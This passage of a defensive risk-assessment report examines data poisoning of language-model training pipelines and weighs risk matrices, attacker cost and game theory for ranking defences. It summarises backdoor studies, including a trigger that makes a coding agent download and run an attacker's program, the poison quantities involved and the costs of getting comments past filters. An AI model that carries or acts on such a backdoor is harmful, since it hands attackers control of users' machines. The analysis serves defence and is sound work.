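The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. Alber and colleagues therefore built a separate checker, which compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught, R, with the share of flagged content that really is harmful, P:

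F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The checker had a recall of 0.919 and an F1 score of 0.857, which implies a precision of about 0.80, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. NYU Langone, where some of the researchers work, says the checker can screen answers almost as fast as a model writes them.

The study measured false text, not injuries to patients. A doctor might spot an error that a worried parent would follow. For medical tools that retrieve documents or take actions, the clinical guidance *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes malicious instructions hidden in those documents as often more pressing than poisoned training data.

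### Commands on a user's computer

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the most serious result so far. In an agent that types commands into a computer, the trigger produces a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so they can decide what the attack does long after the developer has released the model.

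The team trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, in about 500,000 documents written by another AI model. Every model then went through the same clean post-training of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, such as a message. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear naturally when someone at that company asks the agent for help.

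The team ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger. They counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one output. The table shows averages across three training runs, measured after all post-training, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
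| Naturally occurring path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| Naturally occurring path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
| Inserted rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Inserted rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Inserted rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The team prefers the first measure because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That measure is reasonable if the attacker wants to get into one company through any employee's computer. For an employee who makes a single request, the risk with the largest model is closer to 51% than to 93%.

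The two measures also show how unevenly the rare string works. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per try, the share with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

The actual share was 10.5%, so the successes must have come from a minority of prompts, on which the agent produced the command about one time in six.

Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the path trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts before post-training, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs. It worked on 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The team thinks the base model had learned the attacker's rule but not yet how to act as an agent, which the developer's own training then taught it.

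The backdoor was not visible in benchmark scores. On standard tests of the largest base model, the poisoned versions averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Poisoned and clean models also did about equally well on command-line tasks after post-training. Without the trigger, the finished poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of outputs.

The attack became much weaker with less poison. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, the success rate over 32 tries fell from 20.0% with about 500,000 documents to 0.8% with 50,000. It was 1.4% with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens. The difference between the last two figures is too small, and based on too few runs, to suggest that less poison works better. Five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, had no successes.

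The most worrying combination is the path trigger in the largest model. The team didn't test it with any number of documents between 250 and about 500,000, and the number needed for a dangerous backdoor could be anywhere in that range. At the survival rate in the HalfLife estimates, 2,500 documents would require comments on about 63,000 web pages, and 500,000 would require comments on about 12.6 million.

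Larger models were more vulnerable in this study, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted opinion after fine-tuning. The studies differed in the behaviours, poisoned text and post-training they used, so their results don't contradict each other. But an assessor extrapolating to a frontier model would predict greater danger using this study and less danger using Graf and colleagues' results.

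### The same backdoor in different products

The attacker's command is only text until some program runs it. A user of a chatbot without tools would see a strange line in an answer and probably ignore it. If an agent works unattended on a laptop that stores many passwords, the same line could give the attacker control of the laptop.

Matsuoka therefore argues for assessing the whole system, including the model's tools and permissions. An agent without permission to change files can't delete them, whatever its training data contained, and a model on a computer without network access can't send secrets to anyone.

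An assessor who applied the NIST definitions might rate the four harms like this:

| Harm | In a chatbot without tools | In a product that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense after a trigger | Low: the user asks again | Medium: automated work stops wherever the trigger appears |
| Biased recommendations | Low or medium: some buyers choose worse products | Medium: a purchasing agent spends a company's money on them |
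| Medical errors | Medium or high: a patient may follow the advice | High: a false dose enters a patient's record |
| The attacker's commands | Low: somebody would have to copy and run them | High: the attacker can steal or destroy whatever the agent can reach |

The order of harms differs between the columns. In the chatbot, medical errors are the worst harm and the attacker's commands are among the mildest, but in a product that can act, both are high. A single rating for data poisoning hides this difference. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (2024) gives training-data poisoning an overall risk rating of medium.

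*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes EVITA, a car industry method that rates each kind of impact separately and has no formula for combining the ratings. A developer could do the same for each product that uses its base model.

Another approach traces the damage from one part of a system to the next. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, do this for self-driving cars. They draw a graph that links a poisoned dataset to the functions that depend on it, such as detecting pedestrians, and then to the car's decisions. They start with the attack's measured success rate and use probabilities on the links to calculate how much of the damage reaches each part.

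A simple chain for a coding agent might have three links. Suppose the backdoor works on half of the occasions when the trigger appears, 20% of customers let the agent run commands without approval, and 10% of their computers hold something valuable. The chance of a serious loss each time is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%

If the share of customers who skip approval rises to 80% later, the chance rises to 4%, even though nobody has changed the model or planted more text. The developer of a base model can't know this share when it collects the training data, because some of the products don't exist yet.

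### How long the harm lasts

Total harm also depends on how soon the developer finds the problem and what it can then do about it. A backdoor that causes 50 incidents a day will have caused 100 if the developer stops it after two days, and 10,000 if stopping it takes 200 days.

A developer can sometimes stop a poisoned model before it does damage. For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train several GPT models on data that included harmful answers. OpenAI's automatic checks detected harmful behaviour in the fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models and disabled them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had no such checks and produced moderately harmful answers.

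Backdoors are harder for the checks to catch. In a separate test with a 2% poison rate, GPT-4o mini learned a hidden behaviour in computer code to a moderate degree. The checks had apparently let that model through, since the researchers were able to measure the behaviour.

Once a developer knows about a backdoor, its options depend on how it distributes the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can replace it for every customer at once, perhaps with an older version, though that version may have trained on some of the same web pages. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only ask them to stop using their copies.

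Retraining takes longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poison was in the pretraining data, and pretraining the largest model took about 17 times as much chip time as all the later stages together. The backdoor's command always leads to the same web address, so somebody who discovered the address could block it and stop the attack without changing the model. A backdoor that made a coding agent write subtle security holes would have no address to block, but the paper doesn't test whether poisoned web text can plant that kind of backdoor.

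A quick response can't undo some losses. A company can change stolen passwords, but it can't make secrets private again after a thief has read them. Matsuoka adds that an agent with access to backups could destroy them along with the original files, so replacing the model wouldn't bring the files back.

### Is impact easier to estimate than likelihood?

A developer can measure much of a backdoor's impact by poisoning a test model, connecting it to a copy of a real product, and recording what happens. But the developer can't use this kind of experiment to predict how many people will try to plant a backdoor next year.

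Researchers who study power grids have used this difference to avoid estimating likelihood. *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (2017) compares attacks that are about equally hard to launch. It assumes that each has already taken place, which sets its likelihood to 1, and for one class of attack the risk becomes

R = (1 − δ) × I

where δ is the chance that the grid's operator detects the attack and I is its impact. An attack with an impact of 100 and a 90% chance of detection scores 10, and so ranks below one with an impact of 30 and a 50% chance, which scores 15.

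Permissions also give a developer an upper limit on the harm. The developer can list the files, accounts and tools that an agent can reach, and poisoning can't extend that list unless the agent can give itself more access. There is no comparable limit on the number of potential attackers.

But the worst case gives only an upper limit on harm, which may not help to rank threats. Almost any agent with broad permissions could cause a disaster in the worst case, so most attacks on it would be rated high, as most of the traffic attacks were.

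To estimate a harm below the upper limit, an assessor has to guess what the attacker wants. Whoever controls the program in the agent experiment could use it to show a joke, steal money or wipe a hospital's computers. Uncertainty about motive therefore makes impact hard to rate, as well as likelihood.

Laboratory measurements also have gaps. The largest model in the agent experiment had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Tian and Rizoiu also found that a model's answers poorly predicted the decisions that followed. Even for traffic signals, CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals* leaves the effects of false data on larger road networks to future studies.

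Estimates also can't be checked against real losses. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 and found no public case of a hidden flaw spreading through many agents and then causing destruction when triggered.

On balance, impact is easier to estimate than likelihood for a particular backdoor in a particular product, because the developer can test the behaviour and knows the model's permissions. This is less clear for data poisoning as a whole, or for a base model whose uses are undecided. An assessor who rates a chatbot's impact as low would have to reassess it if the company later let the chatbot run commands.

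## What ranking does the matrix give for a frontier training pipeline, and can it be trusted?

To fill in the matrix, a developer has to decide which products it is protecting and what each attacker wants. This example assumes a developer that sells a chatbot and a coding agent built on the same base model. Nobody appears to have published scores for such a pipeline under either the transport rules or the car industry's points, so the ratings below are only illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

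### Eight threats

Attackers use web text in five of the threats. In the illustration, they want a backdoor that makes the model produce nonsense, because researchers have planted this kind with the fewest documents, about 250. Its impact is medium, since the coding agent's automated work would stop wherever the trigger appeared.

Attackers who upload to hubs, supply contractor data or work as insiders can reach later stages of training. Pallakonda and colleagues used about 1,000 fine-tuning examples to teach a small model to leak passwords. These attackers aim for the same result, so the impact is high.

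The first set of likelihood ratings follows the rules of Wang and colleagues.

| Threat | Impact | Likelihood | Reason for the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | Medium | Medium | The attacker controls whole pages but can't see the filters |
| Timed encyclopedia edits | Medium | Medium | The attacker has to predict a changing system, and volunteers remove most bad edits |
| Mass comments | Medium | Medium | About 96% of comments don't get through, but the attacker can post more |
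| Advertisements | Medium | Low | Common Crawl doesn't save the advertiser's text |
| Purpose-built websites | Medium | Medium | Propagandists already run such sites, but a developer can block a whole site at once |
| Hub uploads | High | Low | The attack fails unless the developer chooses that dataset |
| Contractor data | High | Medium | The contractor writes training examples, but reviewers may reject them |
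| Insiders | High | High | An insider knows the pipeline, can tailor the poison to it and can add it after filtering |

The rating for insiders is the most debatable. Few people have this access, so the attack counts as rare under the knowledge rule. But insiders are also best placed to optimise an attack, and Wang and colleagues gave a high likelihood to five of the six traffic attacks they describe as optimised for their target. The sixth, camera spoofing, got a medium likelihood.

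The second set uses the attack feasibility points from the car industry's standard, ISO/SAE 21434. More points mean a harder attack.

| Threat | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | High |
| Timed encyclopedia edits | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 17 | Medium |
| Mass comments | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | High |
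| Advertisements | 19 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | Very low |
| Purpose-built websites | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | High |
| Hub uploads | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| Contractor data | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 17 | Medium |
| Insiders | 4 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 31 | Very low |

The reasons for these points are:

- **Time.** Most of the attacks need up to a month of preparation. A dataset good enough to attract a frontier developer might take six months. Advertisements get the maximum because the attacker would first have to find a way to get the text into a saved page, and no such method is known.
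- **Expertise.** A proficient person can write a backdoor in plain prose. Solving the advertising problem, or hiding a backdoor in data that specialists will review, takes an expert.
- **Knowledge.** A contractor has to know what kind of data the company wants, which is restricted information. An insider's attack depends on details that the company keeps strictly confidential.
- **Access.** Anyone can buy a domain, and commenters only have to get past moderators. Wikipedia is harder than it looks. If 6.5% of malicious edits survive, 250 documents take about 3,850 edits, all timed for the same snapshot, and Wikipedia would probably start blocking accounts long before the last one.
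- **Equipment.** An ordinary computer is enough for all eight.

In the matrix below, "very low" counts as low. There is no low-impact column because no threat has a low impact. Each number is the product of the impact and likelihood ratings, which run from 1 to 3 as before.

| Likelihood or feasibility | Medium impact, transport rules | High impact, transport rules | Medium impact, feasibility points | High impact, feasibility points |
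|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | Insiders (9) | Expired domains, comments, purpose-built websites (6) | None |
| Medium | Expired domains, encyclopedia edits, comments, purpose-built websites (4) | Contractor data (6) | Encyclopedia edits (4) | Contractor data (6) |
| Low | Advertisements (2) | Hub uploads (3) | Advertisements (2) | Hub uploads, insiders (3) |

### Where the two methods disagree

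Insiders rank first under the transport rules and near the bottom under the points. The transport rules mostly measure whether an attack would succeed, and an insider's probably would. The points measure how hard the attack is for someone who starts with nothing, and 21 of the insider's 31 points are for confidential knowledge and access. An employee who already has both would score 10, which counts as high feasibility. The "very low" feasibility rating therefore applies to an outsider who would first have to get hired. Neither rating measures how many employees would want to sabotage their employer.

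The cheap web attacks move the other way, from the middle of the ranking under the transport rules to joint first under the points system. The transport rules rank them lower because an attacker who can't see the filters or test the result has a fair chance of failing. The points system gives little weight to that risk and scores the attacks higher for being cheap.

Counting waiting time as part of the attack could reverse that. A poisoner may wait months for the next model before the attack has any effect. If the assessor counts a wait of up to six months, expired domains get 17 points for time instead of 4. Their total rises from 7 to 20, and their feasibility falls from high to low.

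Four of the six threats from outsiders share a cell under the transport rules, and three share one under the points. A developer would need a different defence for each, such as checking whether a domain has a new owner, removing comments from pages, or blocking a network of new websites. Threats in the same cell have identical scores, so the developer can't use the scores to decide which of these defences to build first.

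### One route in two cells

Mass comments have one place in each version of the matrix only because the commenters in the illustration have one aim. They could instead try to plant a backdoor that makes a coding agent download and run the attacker's program, which is the most damaging backdoor that researchers have planted through pretraining data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the strong version of this attack used about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training data. An AI model wrote the documents by combining 10,000 topics with 50 styles.

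Graf and colleagues calculate the number of pages an attacker must try as

attempts = n / p

where n is the number of documents the attack needs and p is the chance that each attempt reaches the training set. This gives very different results for the two backdoors:

| | Nonsense backdoor | Agent backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Documents needed in the training set | 250 | 500,000 |
| Comments on random pages (p = 0.13%) | 190,000 | 385 million |
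| Comments on pages known to have comment sections (p = 3.9%) | 6,300 | 12.6 million |
| Time to post the smaller number, at one comment a second | Under two hours | Nearly five months |
| Feasibility points | 8 (high) | 21 (low) |
| Place in the matrix, by feasibility | (M, H) | (H, L) |

Only the points for time change, from 4 to 17. Under the transport rules, the nonsense backdoor is at (M, M), and the agent backdoor would be at (H, L) because such a large campaign would run into many more moderators and spam filters.

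The Pravda network gives a sense of what a large real operation can achieve. About 2,200 of its English articles would pass filters like those for Olmo 3. That is almost nine times as many documents as the nonsense backdoor needs, but less than half a percent of the 500,000.

The agent backdoor's low likelihood depends on the assumption that the attack needs 500,000 documents, a number nobody has measured well. If 5,000 were enough, the attacker would need about 126,000 comments, which would take a day and a half to post at the same speed. Feasibility would return to high, and the threat would move to (H, H).

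The number could also be much larger. If the attack needs to poison 0.1% of the data regardless of the dataset's size, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would require about 75 million poisoned documents of the same length. That would take 1.9 billion comments, but Common Crawl's December 2025 release has only about 73 million suitable pages.

The likelihood depends on how the poisoned documents are written as well as how many there are. With the same share of poison and the same trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts when the poison was ordinary prose, but on only 3.2% when it imitated conversations.

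An assessor can therefore rate the likelihood of mass commenting only for a particular route and a particular aim. If they rate its impact by the worst thing comments could do and its likelihood by the easiest, it gets (H, H), which doesn't describe any attack that researchers have demonstrated.

The example also shows that likelihood can depend on impact. For commenters, the more harmful backdoor seems to need far more text, so likelihood falls as impact rises. The link is weaker for contractors, who may need only about 1,000 examples to plant a harmful backdoor.

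### Does multiplying the ratings give the right order?

Under the transport rules, the nonsense backdoor scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the agent backdoor scores 3 × 1 = 3, so the developer would deal with nonsense first. Suppose, however, that the developer could put numbers on both:

| Backdoor planted through comments | Rating | Score | Loss if it works | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
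| Nonsense | (M, M) | 4 | $10 million | 10% | $1 million |
| Agent runs the attacker's program | (H, L) | 3 | $1,000 million | 1% | $10 million |

The expected loss from the agent backdoor is ten times as large, yet it has the lower score.

The ratings were correct, but the numbers 1, 2 and 3 only put the levels in order. Multiplying them treats a high impact as 1.5 times as bad as a medium one, when in this example it is 100 times as bad. In general, a threat at (H, L) has the larger expected loss whenever

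I_H / I_M > p_M / p_L

where I_H and I_M are the high and medium losses, and p_M and p_L are the medium and low chances. Here the left side is 100 and the right side is 10. With ranks from 1 to 3, the left side is always 1.5 and the right side is always 2, so (M, M) wins whatever the real losses are.

### The numbers NIST used

Wang and colleagues took their definitions from NIST's 2002 guide, which has its own weights. NIST gave high, medium and low impact the values 100, 50 and 10, and high, medium and low likelihood the values 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. It then multiplied impact by likelihood and rated a product above 50 as high risk, one above 10 as medium, and anything else as low.

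| Cell | Score with ranks 1 to 3 | Score with the 2002 weights | Risk level in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (H, H) | 9 | 100 | High |
| (H, M) or (M, H) | 6 | 50 | Medium |
| (M, M) | 4 | 25 | Medium |
| (H, L) | 3 | 10 | Low |
| (M, L) | 2 | 5 | Low |

These weights widen the gap between the two backdoors. NIST told organisations to plan corrective action against a medium risk within a reasonable time, but let the responsible official decide whether to accept a low one. A developer that followed this literally would have to plan corrective action against the nonsense backdoor but could accept the risk from the agent backdoor.

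NIST offered the weights as an example and warned that the resulting levels might be subjective. It also told organisations to weigh the costs and benefits of each safeguard before choosing one, so it never meant them to rely on the score alone. Still, under these weights a high impact counts for only twice as much as a medium one, which is too small a gap for attacks whose effects range from garbled answers to stolen passwords.

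NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) replaced the 2002 guide more than a decade before Wang and colleagues used its definitions. Several of its changes address problems that appeared in the illustration:

- NIST now tells assessors to estimate separately how likely someone is to start an attack and how likely the attack is to cause harm once started, then combine the two. This is the split that Wang and colleagues' knowledge rule lacks.
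- An assessor has to state a period, such as the next year. If an attack is almost certain to happen in that time, they may also consider how often it will happen. This suits propaganda websites, which publish every day.
- Assessors may give a range instead of one value. The agent backdoor could then have a likelihood of "low to high", which would show the developer that the number of documents it needs is worth measuring.

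NIST also acknowledges that scales with only a few verbal levels make it hard to rank risks, and that experts may give very different ratings unless each level has a clear definition or examples. It adds that an assessment can miss some risks because of where it starts. The list of eight threats starts from ways into the data. An assessor who started from what the coding agent can reach, such as passwords and customer files, might produce a different list.

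Under the new guide, the assessor still has to judge the attacker's intent. This is the main difficulty, because there is almost no evidence about intent for backdoors in frontier models.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such problems are built into the method. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

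One of his examples, which appears in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably happen often enough to get the highest frequency rating. The small leak does negligible damage each time, so its risk is medium, while the large one gets a high rating. But the small leak spills

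5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week,

which is more than five times as much as the large one. The highest frequency level has no upper limit, so it hides the difference between weekly and constant. A "high" likelihood of poisoning similarly covers both one false page a year and the Pravda network's 10,000 articles a day.

Cox also asked what a matrix would have to look like to be consistent with the multiplication it stands for. The blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains his answer for matrices coloured green, yellow and red, from lowest to highest priority. He set three conditions:

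- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A small rise in impact and likelihood can't take a threat straight from green to red.
- Equal risks get the same colour, as far as possible. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox required it only for red and green.

If impact and likelihood each run from 0 to 1 and both scales are divided into thirds, multiplying the low ends of a cell's two ranges gives the smallest risk it can contain, and multiplying the high ends gives the largest.

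| Cell | Smallest risk | Largest risk | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (L, L) | 0 | 0.11 | Green |
| (H, L) | 0 | 0.33 | Green |
| (M, M) | 0.11 | 0.44 | Yellow |
| (H, M) | 0.22 | 0.67 | Yellow |
| (H, H) | 0.44 | 1 | Red |

Colouring (H, L) red because the harm would be terrible would break the first condition. A threat with an impact of 1 and a likelihood of 0.01 would be red with a risk of 0.01, while a threat whose impact and likelihood were both 0.3 would be green with a risk of 0.09, nine times as high. Yellow fails too, because (H, L) contains risks as small as those in green cells and none as large as those in the red cell.

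Cox proved that only one way of colouring a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets all the conditions. It makes the top right cell red, every cell with a low rating for either impact or likelihood green, and the rest yellow. NIST's 2002 matrix has this pattern, but many others don't. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, reports on a review of papers that used risk matrices. Most of the matrices had inconsistent colours, and in some, red cells held smaller risks than yellow ones.

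A consistent matrix can still put two threats in the wrong order. The risk ranges for (H, L) and (M, M) overlap between 0.11 and 0.33, so a green threat can be riskier than a yellow one. Consistency also means that a rare catastrophe is always green, so a green rating offers little reassurance to a developer worried about the agent backdoor.

### When likelihood falls as impact rises

A risk matrix's ranking errors can become much worse if the more harmful threats are also less likely. Cox found that a matrix may then do worse than putting the threats in random order.

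A matrix with only two levels shows how this can happen. Let "high" mean above 0.5 on either scale. A threat that is low on both gets a low risk rating, and one that is high on one scale gets a medium rating. Suppose that for every threat,

likelihood = 0.75 − impact

| Impact | Likelihood | Rating | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
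| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every threat rated low is riskier than every threat rated medium. Anyone who used the matrix to pick the riskier of two threats with different ratings would therefore always be wrong, and would do better by tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

Poisoning threats won't follow such a neat line, but the comment attack shows the same tendency, since the more harmful backdoor seems to need 2,000 times as many documents. A developer who rates many aims for each route could fill the matrix with such pairs.

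### Attackers respond to defences

Cox made a separate objection in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). The transport primers that Wang and colleagues rely on are based on this formula, and US agencies also used it to decide how to protect infrastructure against terrorists. The formula treats the threat as a fixed number, but terrorists can see what the defender has protected and choose another target.

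Suppose there is a 60% chance each year that somebody tries to plant a backdoor through comments and a 20% chance that somebody tries through their own websites. Either attack works 30% of the time and causes a loss of 100. The expected loss is

(0.6 + 0.2) × 0.3 × 100 = 24

The developer then removes all comments from its training data. Comments accounted for 18 of the 24, so the formula predicts that the expected loss will fall to 6. But if everyone who would have posted comments sets up a website instead, the expected loss stays at 24.

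The defence does help if the alternative is less effective for the attacker. If websites worked only 10% of the time, the expected loss would fall from 20 to 8 after everyone switched, although the formula would have predicted a fall to 2.

Feng and colleagues raise the same issue in their traffic research, noting that an attacker with a limited budget has to look for the most vulnerable places in a road network. The likelihood of an attack on one junction therefore depends partly on how well the city has protected the others.

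The ratings describe the pipeline as it was before the developer acted on them. This is a more serious problem for a developer than badly chosen weights, because better data on past attacks wouldn't solve it. An article by SecurityInfoWatch quotes Cox and colleagues recommending models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing a defence.

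### What the matrix can still sort

Defenders of risk matrices accept many of these criticisms. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, agrees that matrices can mislead, especially when their users are inexperienced or have an agenda. But he argues that they bring some consistency to discussions, keep workshops on track and focus attention on the biggest risks. Even Cox advised using them with caution rather than giving them up.

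In the comments below the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman raised the more technical objection that impact and likelihood are both ranges of possible values, which cannot simply be multiplied like single numbers. On the crewed spaceflight programme where he worked, each level on a five-by-five matrix had a specific engineering definition, and a board examined the data on each risk. The post's author agreed, but replied that many organisations do multiply the two, and that Cox's rules apply to those organisations.

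A developer could borrow the spaceflight approach and define medium likelihood as, for example, a 1% to 10% chance that at least 250 planted documents reach the training set in the next year. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest using shared data to set thresholds for each level. With a definition like this, assessors would be estimating the same thing, though the data would still be missing.

The illustration supports using a matrix for coarse sorting. A threat belongs above another if it rates higher on impact or likelihood and no lower on the other factor, however the two factors are weighted. The eight threats make 28 pairs, and the two methods agree on such an order for nine of them.

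Advertisements rank last in seven of the nine pairs, which would not have happened with a rating based only on access. In the other two, contractor data ranks above hub uploads and above timed encyclopedia edits. The comparison with hub uploads is safer because both attackers want to steal passwords, so the impact is the same. Contractors and encyclopedia editors have the same likelihood rating, but their actual likelihoods could differ a lot within that rating.

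In the other 19 pairs, at least one method produces a tie, the order depends on the weights, or the methods contradict each other. These pairs include most of the comparisons a developer would find difficult, such as comments versus new websites and contractors versus insiders.

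## Which defences should come first if likelihood cannot be scored?

A developer can compare defences without knowing how often attacks will happen. For example, it can measure how much planted text a new filter removes, or work out how much damage an agent could still do with fewer permissions. Four ways to rank defences use this kind of information.

### Ranking by the attacker's cost

A developer can estimate what each attack would cost and deal with the cheapest first. For web text, a rough formula is

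cost = n × c / p

where n is the number of documents the attack needs, c is the cost of each attempt, and p is the chance that an attempt reaches the training set. Suppose each comment costs one cent to post. With 250 documents and the 3.9% chance from the HalfLife estimates, the attack costs about $63. If websites required accounts and the price rose to ten cents, it would cost about $630.

That tenfold increase would stop a student with $100 but not a kettle maker with $5,000, and another tenfold increase would stop the kettle maker but not an intelligence service. Raising the cost of an attack helps only if some attackers can no longer afford it, so a developer should ask which attackers each defence would exclude.

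NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US and allied security agencies, uses similar reasoning. It treats attacks through expired domains and timed encyclopedia edits as viable threats because both are fairly simple to carry out, and expired domains are also cheap to buy.

This method needs only prices, which a developer can look up. But a cheap attack may be one that nobody wants to carry out, and prices can fall quickly when AI does more of the work.

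### Ranking by a measured stage

A developer can also put harmless test comments into stored copies of web pages, run the pages through its own pipeline, and count how many comments survive each stage. Graf and colleagues did this with the Olmo 3 filters. The best defence is the one that most reduces the chance of a comment getting through all the stages.

The table compares three possible changes, for an attacker who comments only on pages that have comment sections.

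| Change | Survive extraction | Survive filtering | Chance per comment | Comments needed for an expected 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 5.48% | 3.94% | 6,300 |
| Halve survival at extraction | 36.0% | 5.48% | 1.97% | 12,700 |
| Halve survival at filtering | 71.9% | 2.74% | 1.97% | 12,700 |
| Remove all comments | 0% | Not relevant | 0% | No number is enough |

On paper, halving survival at either stage is equally good. They can differ a lot against an attacker who adapts.

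Suppose the developer adds a rule that removes the comment sections on half of the suitable pages, halving the share of comments that survive extraction. If the extractor is public, the attacker can run it on each page before commenting and skip pages where the comment would be removed. Each comment on the remaining pages has the original 3.94% chance, so the attacker again needs only 6,300 comments. About 36 million suitable pages would still be available.

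Now suppose the developer secretly raises the quality score that a page needs, so that half as many pages pass the filter. The attacker can't check which pages will pass. Rewording the comments probably won't help much, since it made little difference in Graf and colleagues' test. The attacker would need up to 12,700 comments, but could reduce that number by using a public quality classifier to choose better pages.

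The advantage comes from secrecy, which a filter doesn't always have. An attacker could easily get around a filter that rejected one phrase, but not an extractor that dropped half the comments at random. The developer should ask whether an attacker can predict which text will survive.

A stricter page filter also covers websites that the attacker owns. If pages on those sites passed the filters 5.48% of the time, an attacker would need about 4,600 pages, and halving that rate would double the number. Removing comments would stop the comment attack completely but would have no effect on this route, so a determined attacker could write web pages instead.

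### Letting the attacker respond

Game theory can account for this kind of switching. *PRADA* (Yang, Lei and Zhu, 2024) applies it to navigation apps. In one example, a restaurant owner pays an attacker to send more drivers past the restaurant. The attacker creates fake users who ask for directions along other roads. The app predicts that those roads will be busy and sends real drivers past the restaurant.

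Yang and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The attacker chooses the fake requests, and the app then recalculates everyone's route. The attacker's problem is to

minimise Σ_θ a_θ

subject to x(d + a) ≥ γ

where

- θ is a trip, defined by its start and destination;
- a_θ is the number of fake requests for that trip;
- d and a are the full lists of real and fake requests;
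- x is the number of real drivers whom the app sends down the target road;
- γ is the number of real drivers the attacker wants there.

They tested the model on a small road network with 40 real drivers, 12 of whom would normally use the target road. An attacker who understood the app could raise this to 20 with fewer than 35 fake requests. The impact on a road is the change in its traffic divided by its normal traffic, which here is (20 − 12) / 12, or about 67%. Attackers who spread the same number of requests evenly or at random had less effect on most roads. No attack affected the two roads that were on every route for one of the trips.

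Yang and colleagues then compared two defences against the well-informed attacker. When the app gave each driver an updated route only half the time, the risk fell by half. The other defence limited how far a new route could differ from the one the driver usually gets. It also worked, especially on the roads most at risk, but a tight limit would stop drivers from avoiding a real traffic jam.

The calculation doesn't include a likelihood. It assumes that an attack happens and works out what the attacker would do.

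An AI developer usually must choose its defences before it knows what the attacker will do, so it moves first in its version of the game. The table gives invented losses, in millions of dollars, for a successful attack through each of three routes.

| Defence | Comments | Attacker's own websites | Contractor data | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 20 | 26.7 | 30 |
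| Remove comments | 0 | 30 | 20 | 16.7 | 30 |
| Stricter filter for all web text | 15 | 15 | 20 | 16.7 | 20 |

If attackers chose each route equally often, the two defences would be equally good. But an attacker who can see that the developer removed comments will use a website and still cause a loss of 30. Against the stricter filter, an attacker can cause a loss of at most 20, so the filter is the better choice.

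This method needs the most information. Yang and colleagues knew every road in their network, how long it took to drive, and which routes each driver could take. A developer has no comparable information about the ways into its training data, and leaving one out can change the answer. For example, including an insider who adds data after filtering would make the stricter filter look less useful. The method also assumes that attackers know about the defences and choose well, which may overstate what they can do.

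### Planning for the worst plausible case

A developer that can't give a single likelihood may still be able to give a range, as NIST's 2012 guide allows. It can then work out how likely an attack would have to be for a defence to pay for itself:

p* = C / (L × r)

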